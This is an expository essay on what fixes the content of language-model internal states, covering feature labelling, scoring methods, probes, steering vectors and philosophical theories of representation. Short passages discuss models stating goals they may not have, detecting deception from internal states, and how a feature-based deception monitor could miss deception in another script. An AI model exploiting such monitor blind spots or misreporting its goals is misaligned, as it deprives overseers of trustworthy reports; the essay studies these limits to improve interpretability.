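# Interpretability Labels and Model Self-Reports: What Fixes the Content of a Network's Internal States

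## Internal states, their content, and the externalist view

A language model is a neural network that produces text by computing on long lists of numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this computation in terms people can follow. Much of this work consists of attaching short descriptions to parts of the computation, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "text in Spanish", to say what each part stands for. Since the models produce fluent English, researchers can also ask a model to describe its own states. Whether either description is right depends on what it takes for a state inside a network to be about something. Philosophers were debating that question for people and animals long before language models existed.

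The two descriptions can conflict. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, contains a feature that becomes active on phrases like "rather than…" and "not…". Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, labelled it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models to describe Llama's features. One of these verbalizers (models that turn internal states into text) gave this feature the incompatible description "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". Some of the verbalizers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B itself, but the paper does not specify which one wrote this description, so it may or may not be a case of Llama describing its own feature.

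### Activations, features and what they stand for

A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Text enters as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for each token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this as progressive refinement, in which the list for a word such as "it" starts out generic and takes in information from the other words until the list reflects what the word refers to in that sentence. The final lists determine a probability for each possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers used in these computations, to improve the predictions, without anyone deciding what any particular list should stand for.

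An activation is one such list, the numbers at one layer and one position for one input. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. Single entries seldom line up with anything a person could name, and directions do better. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that researchers treat as standing for one thing. To measure how strongly a feature *v* is present at layer *ℓ* and token *t* of an input *x*, Li and colleagues take the inner product of *v* with the activation *h* at that place:

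$$a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x),\, v\rangle$$

The result is large when the activation points in the same direction as *v* and near zero when the two are nearly perpendicular. The feature for contrasts came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, here about 131,000 per layer.

So far this is arithmetic. Claiming that the direction stands for contrasts is a further step, which the word "feature" tends to obscure. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams (2024) collected passages from two influential interpretability papers that use the word sometimes for something inside the network (a neuron, a direction) and sometimes for something in the input (a dog's snout, a patch of red). Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the physical or mathematical item that represents something, from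 the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the course of the river is the content.

Researchers can know a lot about a vehicle without knowing its content. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a property that a protocol can detect, locate, measure and intervene on, with systematic effects on what the model does, while what the property encodes in human concepts remains an open question. Neuronpedia's catalogue listed Llama's feature for contrasts at the correct address but with the wrong label.

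A state with content can also be correct or incorrect. The blue line can be in the wrong place, even though nothing is wrong with it as a streak of ink. Correlation alone does not provide this standard of correctness. *Use and usability* (2026) describes someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right. Yet the wearer's visual states carry as much statistical information about the scene as anyone else's, so a measure of information cannot detect the wearer's error. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a related point about a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Describing the strip as a representation adds little until some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

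A label can misdescribe a feature in a network, and the feature itself can misrepresent the text. Suppose a feature labeled "contrasts" is active on a passage about sorting algorithms that contains no contrast. The label may be too narrow, or it may be correct and the feature may have misfired. The recorded activations are the same in either case, so choosing between these explanations requires a view about what fixes the feature's content.

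### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the natural view that what goes on inside a system fixes what its states are about. He challenged two assumptions that he thought earlier philosophers held together. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. If both are true, two people in the same psychological state must be using the word for the same things.

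Putnam asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet that matches ours down to a duplicate of every inhabitant, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. It has a different, long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, but it tastes the same and quenches thirst just as well. The thought experiment is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could tell the liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his duplicate on Twin Earth both use the word "water", with the same experiences and the same dispositions to speak and act. Yet Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his duplicate's applies to XYZ. If somebody carried Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he woke beside a lake and said it was full of water, he would be mistaken, although nothing would seem wrong to him. His duplicate would be right to say the same thing about the same lake.

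The two men are in the same psychological state, then, and their words apply to different things. One of the assumptions has to go, and Putnam gave up the one about psychological states. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars could not really be exact duplicates. This is a wrinkle and no more, since one can run the case with a substance that bodies don't contain.)

Putnam's argument was about words. Other philosophers extended it to thoughts, notably Tyler Burge with a case about arthritis. The general position, called content externalism, is that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system, such as its environment, history or linguistic community.

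The Twin Earth case applies to networks with little change. Suppose that Twin Earth has an internet that matches ours letter for letter, and that engineers on each planet train a model on it with the same code and the same random numbers. The two models will have identical weights, so any feature that is active on text about water in our model has an exact counterpart in theirs. If these features have content at all, and if externalism is true of them, ours is about H₂O and theirs is about XYZ, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the difference.

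In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist view, on which two believers in different environments could have different beliefs despite having the same internal computational organisation. They criticise much interpretability research for assuming an internalist picture, and suggest that researchers can bypass much of a system's computational detail by studying its environment and social setting.

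That last suggestion seems too strong. The inside of a system does not suffice to fix content, but it doesn't follow that one can skip the inside. Nobody could have found out that Llama has a state for contrasts without isolating the direction and recording when it is active. Chalmers (2025) is more cautious in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where the interpreter starts from the computational facts about a system "plus relevant environmental facts" and uses them to work out what the system believes and wants.

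Internalists hold that what is inside a system fixes content, or at least the kind of content that matters for explaining what the system does. They point out that both Oscars reach for a glass when thirsty and expect rain to fill the barrel, so it seems that one explanation should cover both. On this view, the shared content is something like *the clear drinkable liquid around here*, and the environment determines only which substance that picks out. An internalist can say the same of the twin models. They give the same output to every prompt, so for predicting their outputs, their states may as well have the same content. Many philosophers accept both sorts of content and argue about which one a given explanation needs. The dispute hardly matters for the feature for contrasts, since that feature is about a pattern in text and the text is the same on both planets. It matters more for features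 about things beyond the text, such as water, a particular person, or the company that trained the model.

### Three questions about one state

Externalism is a thesis about the constitutive question of what makes a state have the content it has. Chalmers explains this question with an analogy from language. Reporting that "+" means addition is different from explaining that it does so because of how a community uses the sign. Causal and functional theories of content are attempts to answer the constitutive question for internal states.

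The evidential question is what counts as good grounds for ascribing a content to a state. A birth certificate is excellent evidence of a person's age but doesn't determine it. Likewise, a researcher may learn what a feature is about from the inputs that activate it, whichever theory of content is right. Evidence of content can also be weaker than it looks. As Millière and Buckner note, decoding information from a network's activations shows that the information is present, but not whether the network relies on it.

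The access question concerns what a system can tell about its own state. In 1750, Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O, but he could not have discovered this by reflection. On an externalist view, a state can have a definite content even if the thinker cannot discover by introspection what gives it that content.

People often confuse these questions, and the feature in Llama is an example. Neuronpedia's label is an answer to the evidential question, but a poor one here. Automated labelling has a language model summarise the inputs on which a feature is most active, and this summary missed the pattern. Li and colleagues judged the label incorrect by comparing it with those same inputs. This is reasonable, but it is more evidence of the same type, and it does not explain why the pattern of inputs should settle the feature's content.

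This case is not unique. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that an automated judge had scored at zero for agreement with the existing labels. They attributed about 43 per cent of the failures to poor labels and about 27 per cent to real mistakes by the verbalizer. Because they were evaluating their own system and looked only at the worst disagreements, these figures don't show how often labels are wrong in general.

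The verbalizer's training gives some reason to doubt that the model looked inward and reported what it found, so its description may not answer the access question. Li and colleagues rewarded the verbalizers for reproducing the kind of labels an outside observer would write after seeing which inputs activate a feature. They also trained a model from another family, Qwen3-8B, to describe Llama's features. Its descriptions scored 70 out of 100 for agreement with the existing labels, against 76 for the Llama model trained on its own features. Li and colleagues attribute Llama's advantage to privileged access to its own internals. They may be right, but Qwen scored 70 without that access, so most of the skill seems to be available to an outsider.

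In an older experiment, described in *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2024) used Gemma 2B, a small Google model without any such training. They prompted it for the meaning of a word, but replaced the word's activation with the direction of one of the model's own features. One feature is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Its automated label described it as a feature for "compile", while the model's answer gave the word's broader meaning without using the word itself.

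Kharlapenko and colleagues took 100 features on which the label and the self-explanation appeared to disagree and assessed by hand which was correct, using two standards. Under the more lenient standard, the model alone was right in 33 cases and the label alone in 9. Under the stricter one, the counts were 20 and 21. (GPT-3.5 wrote the labels from only a few examples, which favors the model in this comparison.) The activations were the same in both counts, so the model's lead disappeared only because the assessors changed what a correct description had to capture. The measurement of reliability therefore depended on an answer to the constitutive question.

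A model's self-report can also be accurate even if the model has no access to what it describes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to say so, without inspecting its own architecture. Conversely, a model can have access to the fact that an internal state is present without having access to its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect that someone has tampered with their activations even when they cannot reliably name the concept the tampering introduced.

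### Stated goals

This matters in practice because developers want to know what a model is aiming at, as well as to catalogue its features. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility that, instead of painstakingly analysing a model's internals, one could simply ask it about its beliefs and goals. The model may well reply that its goal is to help its users. The developer needs to know whether that is true, but training can produce the reply whether or not the model has that goal.

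Examining a system's internal states does not directly settle what its goals are. Chalmers observes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents *kill humans* and in one that represents *don't kill humans*. Even identifying a whole proposition is not enough, because a system may represent that a war has broken out either because it believes so or because it is trying to bring a war about, and the label "war" would fit both cases. Having a goal means standing in a particular relation to a content, and most labels describe only the content.

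The same gap affects attempts to detect deception from a model's internal states. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that, on the standard philosophical definition, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and that it is controversial whether even the most advanced models have intentions in the relevant sense. When a model's stated goal does not match the labels on its features, deception is therefore only one possible explanation. The label may be wrong, the model may have no access to the state in question, or its words and the feature may be about different things. A developer who takes a wrong label as proof of deception could retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

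## How researchers label features and train probes

The roughly 131,000 features in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B are too many to label by hand, so researchers use one language model to write the labels and another to grade them. They also start from a property they care about and train a probe to find it in the activations. With both methods, the name given to a direction depends heavily on which text somebody chose to use.

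### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over a sample of 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they collected 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active. They gave these passages to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the relevant tokens emphasised and the activations listed, and asked it for a short description of the pattern. A language model then tested the description by using it to predict where the feature would be active in other passages. One feature was active on phrases like "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "will return to", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They estimate that writing labels for a million features this way costs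 about $200.

Researchers can only label features that activate on their corpus. In a large sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens. With a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, that figure fell to 1 per cent. The choice of passages also affects the label. Showing only the passages with the strongest activations tends to produce a specific label that fits those passages but misses the weaker ones, while sampling evenly across the whole range can produce a label too broad to be useful.

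### Three ways to score a label

The oldest score tests whether someone who knew only the label could predict the activations. A second language model, the simulator, reads a description *E* and a passage *x*, and predicts how active the feature will be at each token. Li and colleagues choose the description whose predictions best match the real activations:

$$T(v,\ell) = \arg\max_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,\ell,t),\ \hat{a}(x,t,E)\big)\Big]$$

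Here *a* is the true activation of the feature *v* at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, *â* is the simulator's prediction, and 𝔼 is the average over passages. The correlation is 1 if *a* and *â* have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. In an example from Li and colleagues, a direction is active on the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", and a good description is "city names".

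Real labels often score poorly on this test. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that in the 2023 work that introduced the score, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored 0.8 or more. Single neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things, but Li and colleagues found that even the catalogue labels for Llama's sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.43. Feldhus and Kopf also object that the simulator is an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect its skill at guessing patterns rather than the quality of the label. A low score may likewise result from a weak simulator rather than a bad label.

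Detection scoring is an easier task because the language model doesn't have to find the token or estimate the strength. It is given the label and a mixture of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues prefer tests of this type because a typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages, so telling active passages from inactive ones matters more than grading the active ones. They also use a variant called fuzzing, in which the model predicts whether the right tokens within a passage are marked.

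Generation scoring tests a label on new text generated from it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, asked a language model to write five sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right and five that should not. They took the feature's highest activation in each sentence and accepted the label if the average of these was higher for the first five. This test is lenient because even a tiny difference is enough to pass. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses ten texts for each label and measures how far the feature's activations on them separate from its activations on control texts.

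Detection and generation tests can give opposite results for the same label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". The label did well at detection, where a model used it to sort natural passages, presumably because the passages that activate the feature all mention a belt and few of the others do. It did badly at generation because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

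In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) compare generation to precision (how much of what the label covers activates the feature) and detection to recall (how much of what activates the feature the label covers). A label tends to fail at generation if it is too broad, as "belt" was, and at detection if it is too narrow. If a city feature were labeled "Tokyo", text about Tokyo would activate the feature every time, but the label would miss passages about Paris, which also activate it. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence for a label unless it also passes the other.

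### Two labels that fit equally well

Labels that give a feature different meanings can all pass every test on a given corpus. Suppose a corpus has six tokens and a feature has the invented activations below. The candidate labels are "city names" and "capital cities", and the simulator predicts 10 for any token that fits the label and 0 for any other.

| Token | True activation | Prediction from "city names" | Prediction from "capital cities" |
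|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| bought | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cairo | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two labels produce identical predictions, so they must get the same score, a correlation of about 0.99 with the true activations. Detection scoring on this corpus can't separate them either, and adding a million more tokens wouldn't help if every city mentioned in them were a capital.

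Adding the token "Milan", which names a city but not a capital, distinguishes the two labels. If the feature's activation on it is 7, "city names" still scores 0.99 and "capital cities" drops to 0.74. If the activation is 0, the two scores are swapped. Generation scoring might include such a token by chance, but the model that writes sentences about cities may just mention Tokyo and Paris again.

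Even with Milan included, the feature could represent either "city names" or "cities that are European or capitals", and researchers would need another token to tell which. No finite corpus rules out every alternative label, a difficulty related to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Researchers can at least look for tokens that would separate the labels they have thought of.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this search with a system that keeps several candidate labels for a feature. For each label, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 matched prompts that should not. It runs them through the network, scores the label on seven measures, including detection and the size of the gap in activations, and uses the failures to revise the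 label. One feature in a Gemma-2 model was first labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The matched prompts showed that the feature activated mainly on informal French, and all four revised labels included the French. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both remained candidates, and the system flagged the feature as needing more than one label.

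Cases like the French one are good evidence for the method, but the headline statistics are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the original was compared with labels from up to four rounds of revision. If all five labels were equally good and the winner were random, a revised label would win about 80 per cent of the time, or somewhat less if some runs stopped early. So two of the three results are close to chance, and with GPT-4o mini the original label did better than chance.

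### How far labels generalize

Researchers test a label on text much like the text it came from. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, asked whether labels still hold when the same content appears in another language or alphabet. Serbian is unusually good for testing a change of alphabet because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. The two versions of a sentence differ only in their letters.

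Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Each came with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, which made 3,600 texts in all. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. The main experiment used Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, and labels from Neuronpedia. To enter the test, a feature had to be active on both the English original of a sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share neither words nor alphabet. Its label also had to describe a subject rather than a language or a word form. If such a label is right, the feature ought to be active on the other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the fraction of cases in which it was not:

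$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{feature–sentence pairs in which the feature is inactive on the new version}}{\text{all feature–sentence pairs that entered the test}}$$

Karne computed it separately for each layer and each version of the sentences, with these results in per cent:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
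| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrase. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on three versions of a sentence about the Chinese president Hu but not on the Cyrillic one. The gap between English and Serbian probably overstates the problem because Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian, which, as Karne acknowledges, favours those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have that flaw. Features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53, with almost no difference at layer 16.

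Karne suggests that the amount of training text explains the pattern, since Serbian makes up about 0.25% of web pages and most of it is in Latin script. This explanation fits the order of the columns, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Karne also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as a "miss" may have been active a few words earlier.

Karne concludes that a label describes how a feature behaves on the languages and scripts most common in training, rather than the concept the label names. Even if the result holds, the miss rates are also compatible with the feature representing political leaders but recognising them poorly in Cyrillic. Either way, an auditor who relies on a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model may miss deception in Serbian, and could not tell this from the label.

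The scores also depend heavily on which passages are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for roughly 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew a different random set of activating passages from the same corpus, the scores of individual features changed so much that their ranking was close to random. They measured this with a statistic that is 1 when all the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between features, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. Detection, the most stable score overall, reached 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The simulator score was slightly below zero in both.

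Averages over many features were much more stable, with mean detection scores for the smaller model staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. That stability helps in judging roughly how good a whole catalogue is, but it doesn't make a high score for a single feature good evidence that its label is reliable. The study's corpora were small, at 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each, and more text might make the scores more stable.

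### Probes and steering vectors

A label comes from taking a direction and looking for a description. With a probe, the researcher has the description first and looks for a direction. Suppose she wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish angry passages from calm ones. She collects a thousand of each, marks the angry ones 1 and the calm ones 0, runs them all through the model and saves the activation *h* from one layer. She then trains a small classifier on the saved activations:

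$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The list *w* has one number for each entry of *h*, so it is a direction in activation space. The number *b* sets the threshold, and the function σ converts the result into the probability *p*. Training this classifier, called a linear probe, adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the angry passages and low for the calm ones, without changing the model's own weights. Feldhus and Kopf note that a probe can only find concepts somebody thought to look for, which is one reason researchers turned to open-ended labels.

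The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on passages she kept out of the training set. With equal numbers of angry and calm passages, guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy of 95 per cent would show that a flat boundary in activation space separates the two groups. But if the angry passages have exclamation marks and the calm ones don't, the probe may have learned a direction for exclamation marks. Testing it on the passages she kept out won't expose the mistake, because they have the same flaw. Both labels fit the evidence, as with "city names" and "capital cities", and she can again test between them by collecting new examples, in this case calm passages with exclamation marks. Probes for truth and belief, which some checks of a model's stated goals rely on, have the same problem.

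A probe's high accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. An accurate label doesn't show this either, because a feature can respond very selectively to a concept and have little effect on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A sparse autoencoder yielded features that respond strongly when a particular name is the right answer. Suppressing one such feature weakened the model's preference for its name by about 0.7, on a scale where the right name led by 3.7 on average. With fifteen of these features suppressed at once, the model still preferred the right name in 98 per cent of prompts. So a label such as "Mary is the recipient" could pass every test based on inputs even if the model's choice of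 name rarely depends on the feature. The study covers one small model doing one narrow task, so the numbers may not hold for larger models.

Steering vectors bear more directly on what a direction does. A common recipe is to run the model on prompts that have some quality and on prompts that lack it, and to subtract the average activations:

$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{with}}-\bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Subtraction cancels what the two sets of prompts share and leaves what differs between them. Li and colleagues use single pairs for a similar purpose, subtracting the activations for two prompts that differ at one point, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of *v* to its activations as it generates text. They name the vector after the contrast they had in mind. If they contrast formal letters with casual messages, they will call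 *v* a vector for formality, though it may represent letters, or length if the letters were longer.

Features from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as steering vectors, but labels based on the inputs that activate a feature are a mediocre guide to its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, these facts suggest something like trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone. To test a label, they asked a judge model to use it to pick out the text written with that feature amplified from three sets, the other two written with random features amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 features, the judge chose correctly 49 per cent of the time with labels written from activating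 passages, and 56.5 per cent of the time with labels written from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. The second kind of label was generally worse at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that checks each description against both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs that change with it.

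### In what sense the practice is externalist

All these methods identify a state by its relations to things outside the network, such as passages, prompts, generated text and the marks a researcher puts on training examples. Researchers don't get the label "city names" from the 4,096 numbers in a direction alone. The labels that Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote from promoted tokens also depend on something outside the network. Researchers can find those tokens without running any input, by multiplying the direction by a matrix of the model's own weights, but the result is a list of words like "war", and a reader has to know what the words mean in English.

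This is externalism about evidence, which is a weaker claim than content externalism. An internalist can use every method described here and still hold that something inside the network fixes the content, with activating passages serving as outsiders' evidence of what that content is.

Content externalists also wouldn't count a researcher's corpus among the outside things that fix content. Adding "Milan" to the tiny corpus changed the winning label but not the network, so it would be odd to say that the feature's content had changed. In Putnam's story, Oscar's word applies to H₂O because of the liquid in the lakes around him, not because of the samples a visiting linguist bottles. Like those samples, the corpus can be good or bad evidence, in this case about the text that shaped the model. Karne's results suggest that a mostly English sample is poor evidence about Serbian.

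The twin models show that automated labelling tests little about the world beyond text. On Twin Earth, it would give the twin of our water feature the same label, "water". If externalism is true, both labels are correct, because readers on Twin Earth use the word for XYZ. But no step in the labelling compares the two liquids. Each label applies to the right liquid only because its readers share a language with the people who wrote the training text.

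## What would make a feature's label correct

Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, has a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". According to Chalmers, it responds mainly to text about the bridge and pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Other bridges can activate the feature too. If it is active on a passage about the nearby Bay Bridge, either the feature has misfired or its label is too narrow, as with the feature for contrasts. Several philosophical theories of content could settle which is true.

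### Causes and correlations

The simplest theories hold that a state is about whatever it reliably goes with, in the way that smoke is a sign of fire. The American philosopher Fred Dretske stated the idea in terms of probability. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a state *r* carries the information that *p*, on his definition, just in case the following holds under the right background conditions:

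$$P(p\mid r)=1$$

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages, of which ten are about the Golden Gate Bridge and two are about the Bay Bridge, and the feature is active on only those twelve. When the feature is active, the probability that the passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge is 10/12, or about 0.83. Because this is less than 1, the feature does not carry the information that the passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge. The probability that the passage is about one bridge or the other is 1. If content were simply information in this sense, the correct label would be "Golden Gate Bridge or Bay Bridge", and the two activations on Bay Bridge passages, which looked like mistakes, would be correct.

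Relaxing the condition doesn't help. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman requires, among other things, that a representation *R* share some mutual information with the thing *z* that it represents:

$$I(R,z)=H(R)-H(R\mid z)>0$$

Here *H*(*R*) measures the uncertainty about whether the feature is active, and *H*(*R*|*z*) measures the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the passage is about *z*. In the invented corpus, the feature shares 0.073 bits with "Golden Gate Bridge" and 0.094 bits with "Golden Gate Bridge or Bay Bridge". The second figure is the highest possible, because anyone who knows whether a passage is about either bridge also knows whether the feature is active. A label that covers exactly the inputs that activate a feature always reaches this maximum.

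The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a state that dogs normally cause but that a horse causes in poor light. We would naturally say that the observer has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state is about whatever causes it, its content includes horses in poor light as well as dogs, and the state correctly indicates "dog or horse in poor light". To count the horse as an error, a theory needs a reason to include dogs in the content and exclude horses, and causation alone doesn't provide one because both cause the state. The same argument applies to every other error, so on this theory nothing could misrepresent anything.

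This is worse than the problem with "city names" and "capital cities", where one extra token, "Milan", separated the two labels. Here a complete record of how the feature responds to every possible input would not show which activations are errors. Scoring labels by how well they predict activations even favours the disjunction, because it also predicts the misfires.

A feature's most frequent cause doesn't settle its content either, since a smoke alarm that mostly goes off because of burnt toast is still a smoke alarm. Dretske proposed that a state's content is the information it carries at the end of the period in which the system learns to use it, so later activations with other causes can be errors. For a language model, that period would presumably end when training does. But the training text must have included plenty about the Bay Bridge, and if the feature was already active on that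 text, Dretske's proposal gives no reason to call the same response an error later.

Fodor proposed instead that errors depend on correct cases, but correct cases don't depend on errors. A painted mule can cause thoughts about zebras, but only because zebras cause them. On this test, the Bay Bridge activations are errors if they would stop once the feature no longer responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, while the Golden Gate activations would continue even if the feature no longer responded to the Bay Bridge.

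The test gives an awkward result for a model that receives only text, because the Golden Gate Bridge affects such a model only through what people write. If the feature stopped responding to the words "Golden Gate Bridge", it would also stop responding to the bridge. But if people gave that name to another bridge, the feature would still respond to the words. The link to the words is therefore more basic, and the correct label would be "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'". Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts pictures, which makes the bridge itself a better candidate, since the bridge is what the name and the pictures have in common.

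### Selection and function

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents in terms of function. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood is why they survived. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, so it is defective. Ruth Millikan argued that the function of the system that produces a state determines what the state represents, and that natural selection determines the function. A state can therefore misrepresent, much as a heart can fail to pump.

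However, the same history can support more than one content. Toads snap at small, dark, moving objects, which are usually flies. Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what it has the function of being reliably produced by, so the toad's state represents something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Shea looks instead at which outcomes reinforced the behaviour. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies Shea's approach to a frog. Catching food stabilised the snapping, so a frog that catches a black pellet has failed, although on Neander's approach its visual state was accurate.

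Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role for language models as natural selection does for organisms, because it retains the weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike natural selection, training doesn't depend on random mutation, but they consider this difference irrelevant to content.

Whether the bridge feature's label is correct depends on why training kept the feature. Suppose its activity on Golden Gate passages improved the model's predictions, while its activity on Bay Bridge passages made them slightly worse and training never removed this side effect. Then the feature's function is to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the Bay Bridge activations are errors. If its activity improved predictions on both kinds of passage, it is a feature for something like San Francisco bridges, and the label is too narrow. Researchers could look for evidence by suppressing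 the feature on each kind of passage and measuring how much the predictions worsen, though this would test the finished model rather than show how training shaped it.

This gives a reason to count some activations as errors regardless of how often they occur. Landau and Keren add that a state's function depends on the later parts of the system that use it, as well as on what produces it. If later layers respond to the feature by raising the probability of words that fit only the Golden Gate Bridge, its activity on a Bay Bridge passage will make the wrong words more probable.

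A feature's function still depends on what counted as success in training, and for most of its training a language model succeeds by predicting the next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" gets the capital wrong but correctly predicts what people write, so it succeeds by the standard of next-token training. Williams argues that later training on human ratings changes the standard, because raters reject false answers for being false. That seems right when the raters know the facts, but otherwise this training rewards answers that match their beliefs.

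It is also unclear whether a single feature has a function of its own. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a sparse autoencoder picks out directions afterwards, so a given direction may be a by-product. And if content requires a history, the states of an exact duplicate of the network that arose by accident would at first have no content.

Yetman objects to tying content to success at all. A traveller who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Yetman instead proposes that a state represents a thing if the state carries information about that thing that the system can exploit, exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. This excludes correlations that play no part in the behaviour. For example, the map also carries information about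 the ink at the printing works, but the traveller does nothing related to ink. However, the feature could meet all three conditions for both "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco bridges", so the conditions don't determine which label is correct. Yetman deliberately leaves open what determines the exact content.

### Structural correspondence

A map can also represent a city because its marks are arranged like the city's streets. On structural theories, internal states represent things in the same way, so we would judge feature labels as a set. Williams describes a study of BERT and two other models trained only on text, in which the distances between activations for colour words modestly but significantly matched the perceived differences between the colours. On a structural theory, "violet" is the right label for one of these states if its relations to the states for "turquoise" and "olive"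 roughly match violet's relations to those colours.

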